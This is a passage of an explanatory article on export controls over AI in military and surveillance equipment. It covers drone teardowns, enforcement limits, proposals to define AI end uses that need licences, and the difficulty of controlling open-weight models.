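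Teardowns are better at proving that a part got through than at measuring how well controls work. Investigators see only the weapons they recover, in whatever condition they land. They usually count kinds of parts, so one cheap American capacitor counts as much as the main processor. An American brand name does not show that the chip was made in the United States or that its maker sold it to anyone suspicious. Teardowns also cannot count the drones that Russia failed to build for lack of chips. A recovered Jetson module shows what computer the drone had, but the AI model may be encrypted or destroyed, and its weights could have come from anywhere.

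### How much delay and cost are worth

Since 2022, controls on users and destinations have made a large, determined buyer pay more, wait longer and buy less. Whether this would matter for AI in ordinary equipment depends on the controlled part's share of the product's value. Paying four times the normal price for a $250 computing module adds $750, or 1.5%, to the cost of a $50,000 drone. Paying four times the normal price for a machine tool is a much heavier burden on a factory that cannot do without it.

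A manufacturer of 10,000 drones needs 10,000 processors but only one copy of the model weights. Customs data can show a fall in the number of processors arriving, while halving the supply of models would achieve nothing if a single copy got through.

Enforcement is small compared with the trade. YAC News counted six companies that the Commerce Department had fined over exports to Russia since January 2025, for a total of $5.6 million. A case can require investigators to follow a serial number through distributors in several countries, and a small agency can't do that for every part found in a drone. The pressure on banks in India seems to have worked faster, although Risinger and colleagues think that Russia and India's own efforts to balance their trade may have contributed. Banks can notice a sudden flow of millions of dollars, but they are unlikely to notice payments for a few hundred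 headsets.

Unlike list entries, the rules covered the Jetson module when its destination was Russia without anyone having to decide whether it was an AI chip. They also let a government stop a sale it knows is bad before a list entry exists, and they give honest companies a reason to check large orders.

### Naming the uses of AI that matter

Outside the rules for Russia, the existing catch-alls barely address AI. For nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, treaties and export control groups set out when officials should refuse a licence. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI points out that there is no comparable agreement on which military or security uses of AI are dangerous enough to need special treatment, despite years of debate about autonomous weapons and software that selects targets.

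Under his 2026 proposals, governments would state which end uses of AI require a licence and which of those call for particular restraint, such as building a model into a fully autonomous weapon. He also suggests extending military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users, where an AI model might be diverted or used in grave violations of human rights or the laws of war.

Either change would help in the police ministry example. A published end use such as "identifying or listening to people without their knowledge" would cover the headset whether its encryption put it in 5A992 or EAR99, and whether its data came from a microphone or a telephone network. An exporter can more easily judge whether a police contract involves that use than whether voice separation was the product's "main purpose". Wider military end-use rules in the EU could also cover an army that wears the headsets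 instead of building them into something else.

Under either change, a shop still wouldn't know what an anonymous buyer intends, and a broad definition could make companies refuse harmless customers in poorer countries because checking them costs more than the sale is worth. Open-weight models are even harder to control, because BIS's military rules do not cover most published software and technology. An army that downloads a published speech model and retrains it on its own recordings may never deal with an exporter.
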